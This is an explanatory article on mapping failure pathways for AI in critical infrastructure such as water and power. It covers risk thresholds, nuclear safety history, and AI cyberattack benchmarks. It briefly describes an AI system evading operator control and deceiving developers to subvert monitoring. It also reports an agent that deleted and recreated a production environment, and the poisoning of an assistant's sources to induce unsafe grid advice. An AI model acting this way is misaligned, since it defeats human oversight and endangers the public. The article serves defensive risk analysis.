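# Mapping Pathways to Catastrophic AI Failure to Find Weak Points in Critical Systems

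## What does mapping pathways to catastrophic AI failure mean?

Mapping pathways to catastrophic AI failure means tracing, step by step, how a failure or misuse of an AI system might affect power, water, communications, finance or another essential service. At each step, the analyst notes what could prevent the next one. The map shows where protection is weak, which helps the people who run and regulate these services decide what to protect first. Engineers developed this method of risk analysis for nuclear reactors in the 1970s, and researchers have been applying it to AI for about ten years.

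This section uses an invented case to explain its terms. A water company in a town of 40,000 people uses an AI system to forecast demand and set the pumps that fill the reservoir. One Friday evening the supplier installs an update, and the new version slows the pumps because it wrongly forecasts that an ordinary dip in water use will last. The reservoir has a low-level alarm, but it sounds late because someone lowered its threshold after a run of false alarms in the spring. The operator on duty sees the water falling but waits, because the forecast also shows it falling. By Saturday noon the company wants to run the pumps by hand, but the two people who know how are away, and the town has no running water for three days.

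A *pathway* is the whole sequence from a hazard to a stated harm. The *hazard* here is the AI system's control of the pumps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the standard definition of a hazard as "a potential source of harm", so the hazard was there all year, even during the months of good forecasts. The *initiating event*, the first departure from normal operation, is the bad forecast on Friday evening. Three *barriers*, things that can stop a pathway from going further, stood between that forecast and the dry taps: the alarm, the operator and manual control. Each had a *vulnerability*, a weakness that allowed the failure to continue. The alarm had the wrong setting, the operator trusted the forecast, and only two people could work the pumps. The *consequence* is three days without water and any effects on the hospital and the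 fire brigade.

Part of the method's appeal is that little in this story is specific to AI. The company cannot rule out a bad forecast from some future update, but it can correct the alarm right away.

Governments class the water company as *critical infrastructure*, meaning the physical and digital systems, such as power, water, transport, communications and finance, whose loss would gravely harm safety, the economy or security. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with at least one lead federal agency, according to *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The company's office information technology handles bills and email, while its *operational technology*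 consists of the computers and controllers that run the physical equipment. An AI error in billing annoys customers, but the AI system in the example is part of the operational technology, where an error can change the flow of water.

### How much harm is catastrophic?

Three days without water in one town is a serious failure. Whether it is a catastrophe depends on where the threshold is set, and people who work on AI risk set it at very different levels.

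California has put one into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026; the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The full text, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

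- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law also excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

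Researchers often use a much higher threshold. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. It uses "catastrophic risk" loosely to mean widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Chin uses the same wording. Three million deaths, for example, would be 60,000 times the Californian figure.

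The choice changes which pathways an analyst keeps. If the dry weekend falls in a heatwave and 60 people die, the deaths pass California's threshold, but the pathway doesn't count because a small forecasting model is not a frontier model. Even if the company had used a frontier model, a plain mistake is not one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers. If a frontier model running unsupervised carries out a cyberattack on the same company and 60 people die, the pathway does count under California's law. Neither pathway comes close to meeting the researchers' measure unless the failure can reach a great many other towns. A third pathway could meet the researchers' measure but not California's: over a decade, utilities hand over more and more decisions to AI until nobody can take them back. The law doesn't cover this because there is no single incident, but "gradual loss of control" is one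 of the six catastrophic risks that Chin maps, and it could disrupt the global order with few deaths that anyone could trace to it.

Both thresholds are conventions. An earlier version of the California bill set its threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and legislators then halved it. The bill's definition is also meant only to settle what AI developers must assess and report, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it applies to about five to eight companies. An analyst who used it to study infrastructure would exclude nearly every accident from the start. One who used the researchers' threshold would keep only pathways in which failures spread, and so would recommend protections against spread. A local utility needs the lower threshold and a national government probably needs both, and each map should state its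 threshold at the top.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale map of this kind was of a nuclear power plant. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated what accidents at American reactors might do to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission began the study, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), finished it. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the work, which involved some 60 people over three years and cost about four million dollars.

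Rasmussen's team had no core meltdowns to count, because commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. So the team broke the accident into events whose frequency was on record, such as pump failures, valve failures, and mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. It started with an initial failure, such as a break in the cooling system, and traced what would happen if each safety system in turn worked or failed. Using diagrams called event trees and fault trees, it screened thousands of potential accident paths for the ones that would account for most of the public risk. The probabilities of the paths to a meltdown added up to about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a meltdown each year.

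Earlier attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster had failed. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history published by the NRC, begins in 1953, when the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford weapons-plutonium site proposed treating a disaster as a "chain of events" and working out the probability of each link. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and the statisticians did not understand the reactors, while the engineers did not understand the statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at as little as 10<sup>-16</sup> per year, or one accident in roughly 700,000 times the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission blamed the error on *common-mode failures*, in which several components fail through one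 shared weakness. If one crew services two pumps wrongly, both will fail together, and multiplying their separate failure rates gives a probability that is far too small. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* treats the study as much as the culmination of decades of trouble as a beginning.

The study became the origin of the method by changing what engineers worried about. Designers had built reactors to survive a list of "credible" accidents, the classic one being a large loss of coolant. The study found that large losses contributed less to the risk than people had thought, and small ones more. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant. Bartel gives the three questions that define risk in this tradition, from a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan: what can go wrong, how likely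 is it, and what are the consequences? Bartel says that answering them lets analysts find vulnerabilities and see where resources would do most good, which is also the hope for AI.

The study's numbers held up less well than its map of accident sequences. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the methods but found that the team had understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which contains the figures above, and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The summary itself admitted that there was "no way of proving" that the team had considered every accident sequence. The team thought a serious omission unlikely, partly because a large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts. Every path to such a release therefore includes that event, and an analyst can work outwards from it. AI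 failures in infrastructure can harm a city through its water, its payments or its hospitals, and no single event is common to all these paths. Confidence that a map of AI failures is complete therefore needs some other basis.

### Systems, spread and failed prevention

To study catastrophes on a world scale, analysts first need a way to sort very different dangers. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, proposes describing any such scenario by three things: the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and how people fail to prevent or mitigate it. In the paper's example, nobody has the technology to deflect an asteroid (failed prevention), so it hits and raises dust that circles the globe (spread) and blocks enough sunlight to ruin the food supply (critical system).

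Avin and colleagues define a *critical system* as any system or process that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The term covers more than critical infrastructure. They arrange such systems in seven groups, from physical and biogeochemical systems, through the cells and organs of the human body, up to ecological and "sociotechnological" systems. Food supply, health care and the utilities that support them belong near the top of that order. Spread mechanisms fall into three groups: natural processes on a global scale, networks that people have built, and replicators, which copy themselves as a virus or a computer worm does. Most infrastructure failures do not become global catastrophes because they do not spread far enough. One region's crop failure is far from a global catastrophe, as Avin and colleagues point out, and the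 failure of one town's water supply is even further from one.

Failures of prevention range from individual misjudgement to breakdowns between institutions, so a regulator can be a barrier with a vulnerability, just as an alarm can. One example is the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, where the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. The same conflict had led the US Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, while the Reactor Safety Study was under way.

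Avin and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, on which they place eight hypothetical scenarios: asteroid impact, volcanic super-eruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, the shock of abruptly ending a geoengineering programme, and "weaponised artificial intelligence". In the introduction they also mention accidents with advanced AI, and call both accidents and weaponisation "more speculative" than nuclear winter, but the grid has no separate entry for accidents. The paper's closest description of how a digital weapon would act is a passage on cyberattacks, which could cascade through networks at the speed of digital communication, shut down health and security systems, and disrupt mines and power plants. A self-copying program would speed the spread by adding a replicator to the network.

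The authors expect the grid to help set priorities because scenarios with unrelated causes can fall in the same square. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war all threaten to block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all three and may deserve more attention than any one of them would suggest. Resilient digital systems are another candidate, since they would limit disruption "by error or malice". This argument is attractive for infrastructure because a water company that can run its pumps by hand has some protection whether a bad update or an attacker has disabled the automatic control.

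They caution that a measure should not rank higher just because it bears on many risks, since the probability of those risks and the measure's effectiveness and cost also matter. A measure might help only slightly with each of five scenarios, and those five together might be less likely than a sixth that it doesn't address. They treat the number of squares a measure covers on the map only as a reason to look at it more closely.

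The grid shows systems and spread but leaves out failures of prevention, which the paper treats as too fine-grained to tabulate. The paper gives the example of a "natural pandemic", which is one scenario on the grid, though it matters a great deal for policy whether the disease got loose through neglected veterinary surveillance or a laboratory accident. Similarly, a water company that knows weaponised AI threatens utilities still needs a pathway with its barriers marked to work out which alarm to fix, which is why mapping should follow classification.

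### Where AI enters a pathway

For infrastructure, the US government lists three categories of AI risk as starting points. According to GAO, they appear in guidance that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, issued in December 2023 to the federal agencies that had to assess AI risks in each sector. In *attacks using AI*, attackers use AI to automate, plan, strengthen or scale up physical or cyber attacks. *Attacks targeting AI systems* manipulate the AI that supports infrastructure into doing harm. *Failures in AI design and implementation* are deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI system that lead to malfunctions or "unintended behavior". A later, voluntary DHS framework uses the same categories, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

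All three can end with the same slow pumps. In the first, criminals use AI to deceive the water company's staff into giving them access, which can happen even if the company owns no AI. In the second, someone deliberately misleads the forecasting system. The third is the Friday update. They differ in the earliest barrier that could have stopped the failure: the company's ordinary security in the first, its control over who can influence the forecasting system in the second, and a trial of the update before it went live in the third. An analyst who merged the three would still predict the dry taps but would miss the easiest places to intervene.

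In a fourth route, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions. Without any attack or any breakdown in the usual sense, the system pursues an aim that its operators did not mean to give it and resists or evades their attempts to correct it. Koessler and Schuett use the common term "misalignment" when the fault lies in the system's goals, and they note the worry that a highly capable system might seek power and eventually take control. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as catastrophic risks in their own right. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably limit, correct or stop what an AI system does. California's SB 53 counts evasion of control in its definition of catastrophe. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic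 risk.

The case for treating systems that evade control as a separate route is that they can affect the barriers differently, although the third official category, "unintended behavior," is broad enough to include them. In the Friday failure, the operator was badly placed to catch the problem but nobody was misleading them, and an analyst could reasonably estimate how often a person in that position would miss it. A system that evades control may itself cause the human check to fail, and may also defeat the alarm and the manual override. These failures are then no longer independent, and past rates of human error are a poor guide to them. Pathways of this kind call for barriers that the AI system cannot alter, such as a fixed mechanical limit on how far the pumps can slow down.

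## How could AI inside critical infrastructure cause harm?

The forecasting system in the water company example controlled the pumps directly. Many AI systems in infrastructure only show a forecast or suggest a repair, so their mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them. When a system controls equipment itself, a wrong command reaches the equipment unless a technical limit stops it. An analyst therefore needs to know early which actions each system is allowed to take without human approval.

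### What AI does now

Utilities use AI to balance electrical load and detect unusual behaviour on the grid, and transport systems use it to coordinate traffic and predict disruptions, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Energy companies use it to predict which equipment needs maintenance, and banks use it to detect fraud. Much of this is older than chatbots. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 Treasury report that banks had relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade. A Department of Energy report from the same year found that the power industry had long used machine learning to analyse readings from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI has since extended these uses to planning the grid, choosing sites and supporting operations.

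OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes uses of AI that include dashboards for control-system data, real-time load management and, more recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. Dashboards and decision-support tools inform or advise people, but a load manager can change what the grid does without human involvement. An *agent*, an AI program that carries out tasks by operating other software, may advise or control, depending on the permissions its owner gives it.

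Good figures on how many utilities have reached each stage are hard to find, but ARI collects several on AI use in general. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 percent of US federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees said they used AI at least several times a week. In a 2025 survey, 51 percent of professional software developers used it daily. An MIT study from the same year found that 40 percent of the companies it surveyed had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT, but only 5 percent had brought a system built for business use into production. These figures cover office work and programming rather than utility operations, and AI is changing so fast that they are already out of date. The MIT result also suggests that chatbot use among a utility's staff is a poor guide to whether AI controls its pumps, so an analyst has to ask each operator.

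### How it goes wrong

A forecasting model learns from past records how water demand varies with the weather, the season and the day of the week. It works well while conditions resemble those records, but in an unprecedented heatwave the pattern may change, and the model still produces a number that looks as reliable as any other. Suppose its forecasts are off by 2 percent on 360 days of the year and by 30 percent on five days of extreme heat. The supplier can truthfully advertise an average error of about 2.4 percent, but the large errors all come when the reservoir has the least water to spare. One barrier is an automatic check on whether today's conditions lie within the range of the training data, with a fixed pumping schedule to fall back on if they don't.

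The mismatch can also grow slowly, as pumps wear and pipes narrow. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025) lists this drift among the significant risks, along with AI that bypasses safety processes. Nine cybersecurity and law enforcement agencies from seven countries issued the guidance in December 2025, led by CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia. Testing at installation will not catch drift, because the model is still accurate then. The output of generative models can also vary at random, as Department of Energy researchers pointed out in the report that ARI cites. A safe answer in one test therefore doesn't guarantee a safe answer to the same question next week.

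A sound model can still cause harm if its information is bad. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes how an AI system can be compromised before a utility switches it on, through the training data, the model, the software around it or the documents it consults. A tampered-with model may pass the buyer's tests because the bad behaviour appears only in conditions that the tests left out. The main safeguard is an inventory of where every part came from. The survey notes that tools for compiling one are immature, and no inventory will list the dependence created when a technician consults a public chatbot without permission.

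Many organisations rely on a person to approve what the AI recommends. Amazon's top security engineer considers this arrangement broken because people review inconsistently, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). Repetition is a large part of the problem. If an assistant's advice is right 199 times in 200 and an operator reviews 20 recommendations a shift, careful checking will find nothing wrong on about nine shifts in ten. After a few months, an operator facing forty alarms has good reason to accept advice that looks right. The check is more useful if the operator has a separate source of information. The water company's operator relied on the forecast itself.

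When an AI acts directly, there may be no time to check its actions. A controller that adjusts a setting every two seconds will make 150 adjustments in the five minutes an operator takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. AI protective systems can also spread a disturbance by amplifying unstable control actions, according to Thapa and colleagues. Agents raise a related concern because they choose their own steps. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) paper warns that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *'We may be flying blind'*.

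Amazon's experts have therefore warned about both unsupervised agents and the people who supervise agents. Both warnings are reasons to use barriers that work whether or not anyone is paying attention, such as the fixed limit on the pumps. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for a system with narrow permissions, limited connections, a way to reverse its actions and human approval for some of them. Human approval is one of several barriers in such a system, and it is not reliable enough to play a much larger role.

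Loss of manual skill removes a barrier that the map may still show, rather than starting a failure itself. The water company planned for staff to run the pumps by hand, but only two people could. The better the automatic system works, the less practice staff get, so the weakness grows during the years when nothing goes wrong. Regular drills would expose it, though some pumping would be inefficient on those days. The concern about AI in utilities is still mostly inferred from earlier kinds of automation, but a company can easily check for the problem by asking who on tonight's shift could take over.

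### The grid operator's assistant

These mechanisms are most dangerous in combination, as in a hypothetical case that Thapa and colleagues describe. A company that runs high-voltage transmission lines buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise on operations. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources or a model update. Later, when the grid is under stress, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action or diagnosis. The operator, who is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some of the facts, accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.

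Even if no component breaks at this point, the action may put more strain on neighbouring systems by changing the settings that control when equipment disconnects itself, or the assumptions used to dispatch power. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

Security specialists already have terms for parts of this example, such as data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception. Thapa and colleagues accept these terms but argue that they do not explain how one bad document becomes a problem for a whole system. They propose five dimensions of risk instead. The table applies each dimension to the example and gives the number of sources in their survey that are relevant to that dimension.

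| Dimension | What happens in the grid example | What it adds to a map of pathways | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the attacker to plan and target the manipulation | A reason to expect more attempts, from more people | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | The corruption enters through a document source or an update | A starting point outside the control room, where checks on origin could stop it | 65 |
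| Cross-system propagation | Other tools reuse the error and neighbouring systems take the strain | The extent of the harm, and the links that someone could cut | 23 |
| Control authority | A hurried operator approves opaque advice | A realistic estimate of the human barrier, and a case for limiting which actions the assistant can prompt | 40 |
| Response capacity | Vendor and operator are unsure who must diagnose the fault | The length of the disruption, and the need for a rehearsed plan | 35 |

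The framework is most useful at the beginning and end of the pathway. An analyst who started from the control-room screen would see a bad recommendation and an operator who accepted it, and would probably propose more training. An analyst who also considered infiltration would place the earliest barrier months before, perhaps in the vendor's contract. Considering response capacity extends the map past the moment of failure to include who has to find the fault at three in the morning, which the contract could also settle. Differences in response capacity may make one outage last two hours and another two days, even if both had the same initiating event and the same failed barriers up to that point.

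The evidence behind the five dimensions is very uneven. The survey covers 226 sources, and a source can count towards more than one dimension. About 69 percent concern what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and about 10 percent concern how failures spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are difficult to observe. The counts reflect where researchers have looked and are a poor measure of where the danger lies. The shortage of evidence on spread is a problem for mapping catastrophes, which depend on it.

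The framework has two limits for analysts. Its dimensions don't occur in a fixed order, and several can operate at once, so the analyst still has to work out the sequence for each case. The survey also focuses on security and includes accidents only where they overlap with concerns such as misuse, poor governance or loss of operational control. But the failure in the grid example could happen without an attacker. If an engineer forgets to withdraw an old manual, the assistant can give the tired operator the same bad advice.

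Thapa and colleagues also point out that research on AI security often assumes conditions that utilities don't have. Researchers can take a system offline and inspect the model, but a grid operator has to keep the power on, may have bought a model that the vendor won't let it inspect, and runs that model alongside decades-old equipment. Some barriers that work in a laboratory will therefore be impossible to install, and a map that includes them will make the grid look safer than it is.

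### AI and infrastructure depend on each other

A failure in a service can also harm the AI system that relies on it. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn depends on data centres, which need power and water, and on telecommunications to carry the information.

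The two dependencies can form a loop. Suppose a storm cuts power to a region, including a data centre whose backup generators then run out of fuel. The grid company loses the AI assistant that helps it plan repairs, so both the power and the data centre stay off for longer. This loop only forms if the company can't plan the repairs without the assistant. Pendleton and colleagues expect that condition to become more common as AI gradually displaces human labour and leaves people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

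Pendleton and colleagues base their case on a year of research and on experience with earlier technologies. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The researchers see the same pattern with AI, but with higher stakes. A model that fails at a bank may send someone a needless fraud alert, while one that controls a utility may leave people without power or water. They also cite their own 2024 paper on the risk of concentrating so much computing in a few cloud companies, and say later outages have confirmed that risk. The comparison with the internet is good evidence that safeguards cost more when they are added late, but weaker evidence about how often AI will fail, since a model can go wrong without an intruder.

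Drawing on that history, Pendleton and colleagues apply established practices for reducing the risk of new technology to AI in infrastructure. They direct their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations. They want these measures in place now, while investment is large enough to cover the extra cost and before changing course becomes too expensive. Kolasky makes part of the programme more specific in *From Code to Concrete*, which calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, so that one failed component does not bring down the rest.

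Others put more weight on protecting the data centres. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) names power disruptions, physical attacks and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to them. It recommends federal security standards, faster permits for power projects and an authority to coordinate the dependencies between water, power and data. It also calls for at least $500 billion in computing capacity and $2 billion in cyber and physical defences by 2030, beyond current projections. ARI wants the president to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, which would give it a lead agency and a formal way to share threat information.

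Stronger data centres would help with the storm but not with a bad update like the water company's. Trained staff and working manual controls would help in both cases, so a utility has good reason to begin there. A national government has to consider data centres as well, because many of the services it is responsible for may rely on the same one.

### The record so far

The best-known disruption involving an AI agent happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in December 2025. According to the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the matter, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was down for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays this account and a claim that AI tools were involved in at least one other outage.

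Amazon disputes most of this account. It says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and calls the report of a second event "entirely false". It attributes the interruption to user error, a badly configured role that could have led to the same result with any tool or none. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

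The two accounts describe similar pathways to failure. In both, someone with too much access used a tool that could make destructive changes, and no second person had to approve them. The Decoder reports, and Amazon confirms, that peer review became mandatory for this kind of access only after the incident. Whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to choose the destructive option is still disputed, and one incident can't settle that, but the repair is the same in either case.

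A second case, from March 2026, resembles the grid example but had no attacker. Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked customers out of checkout, prices and account information for six hours. Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that AI wrote none of the code involved, and that only one incident involved AI, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Press reports describe a wider problem. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents over several months, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that the executive in charge planned to add "controlled friction" to the most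 critical deployments. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

Much larger failures have happened without AI. In October 2025, an AWS outage of about 15 hours disrupted hundreds of companies, including Apple and McDonald's, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Cloud Reputation Takes Hit After Outage Lasting 15 Hours* (2025). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Although the outage was not an AI failure, it shows how many companies a fault at one cloud provider can affect, which matters to any utility that runs its AI there.

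This evidence is limited. The two incidents that involved AI affected a spending report and a shop, and neither cut off anyone's power or water. They support some of the links in the grid example, namely that people act on bad advice and that tools with broad permissions do damage. They do not show those links leading to the failure of an essential service, let alone a catastrophe. Serious failures may be rare, or few people may hear about them. Much of what the public knows about both Amazon cases came from leaks to journalists at large newspapers, and a bad forecast at a small water company might never become known outside the company.

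### The case for AI in the control room

Operators install these systems because they expect them to prevent failures. Predictive maintenance is meant to find a worn pump before it breaks, and a system that monitors thousands of sensors may notice a fault that a person would miss. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), predicted that AI would bring both better tools for detecting and responding to cyber threats and new threats. In finance, ARI cites a Treasury announcement that improved fraud detection, including machine learning, prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, although the announcement credits the whole effort, not AI alone.

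Kiro, the tool in the December incident, also provides an example of AI doing this work well. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), by a developer on the Kiro team, describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI service was stalling partway through its answers. Within 14 minutes, an agent had ruled out the competing explanations and written a diagnosis with a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do. This is the vendor's account of a single incident, so it doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. The agent's permissions are more informative. 96.9 percent of its actions only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest, whereas in December the same product had been able to delete things.

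A fair map therefore has to include the failures that AI prevents. If the water company removed its forecasting system, it would go back to the mistakes that people made without one. Suppose it used to have ten pump failures a year, and AI maintenance prevents four of them but causes a new one, leaving seven. If each old failure stopped one pump but the new one stops every pump at once, the town avoids four minor repairs but goes a weekend without water. Counting only failures per year would make this look like an improvement.

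## How could AI harm infrastructure from outside?

Besides criminals who use AI, the water company could face two other dangers from outside. A government could release a program that attacks utilities without human direction, or an AI system working on an unrelated task could enter the company's computers without anyone intending it. The company can make a criminal's work harder, but only governments can decide which weapons to build, and the operator of a stray AI system is best placed to contain it.

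### People who attack with AI

Attackers already use AI against utilities. In January 2026, hackers broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. They used commercial AI tools to plan their work, write software and identify industrial systems, but did not get into those systems, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*, which summarises findings by the industrial security firm Dragos. In August, the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of an "active threat" from AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers exposed to the internet. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies had seen reconnaissance and preparation by attackers they could not identify.

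Until recently, it was unclear how much AI helped such efforts. An earlier RAND study found that people who used AI on hacking tasks got no statistically significant benefit and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared humans with AI agents and concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without expertise. An agent carries out the steps itself, so it can help people who couldn't follow a chatbot's advice.

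The most detailed public measurements of AI models' ability to carry out cyber attacks come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with seven. On the corporate network, with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest. The best single run completed 22 steps. A human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 for the whole attack. On the industrial range, even the latest models averaged only 1.2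 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three.

Agents also performed better with a larger token budget, and each tenfold increase added a roughly equal amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Letting an agent run for longer takes no technical skill, so an analyst assessing whether a given model can complete an attack also has to consider how much the attacker will spend.

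The industrial result was soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the industrial range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed the corporate range in six of ten. AISI also estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and they succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could barely measure their limits.

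Models that anyone can download are not far behind, and their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use. The US standards agency, NIST, found that one of them, Kimi K3, completed the 32-step corporate range in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Both of AISI's original ranges simulate small, undefended networks that the attacker has already entered. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its most difficult range to date according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a research company's office network, not a power plant. The network has modern protections and no planted route through them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control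 in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI listed many caveats. The developers' safeguards and some of the usual Windows protections were off, nobody was on duty to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. These gaps may explain why Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation, found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. "Hardened" covers many degrees of protection, and a utility would need to know which degree it has before using either result to judge its own risk.

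A test closer to attacks on power and water systems came from the cybersecurity company Frenos in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models. In 2,520 of these, a model received information about an industrial system and had to construct a complete plan of attack to reach a set objective. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 percent of these attempts. Three others that the researchers also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent and the best American one in 5.2 percent.

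If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, too many for chance to explain the difference between 90 and 32 percent. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether ability, age or built-in refusals caused the difference. The study also tested only planning. A model that writes a sound plan may still fail to carry it out when the first command produces an unexpected response. Frenos sells security, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, although it also published low scores, which suggests it wasn't trying only to frighten customers.

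The low scores may underestimate the models, because Frenos used a simple setup to guide them. In a separate test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models, 67 points behind Mythos. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, it rivalled Mythos once the testers added a harness, software that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task. A ranking of models alone is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker with a good harness could do.

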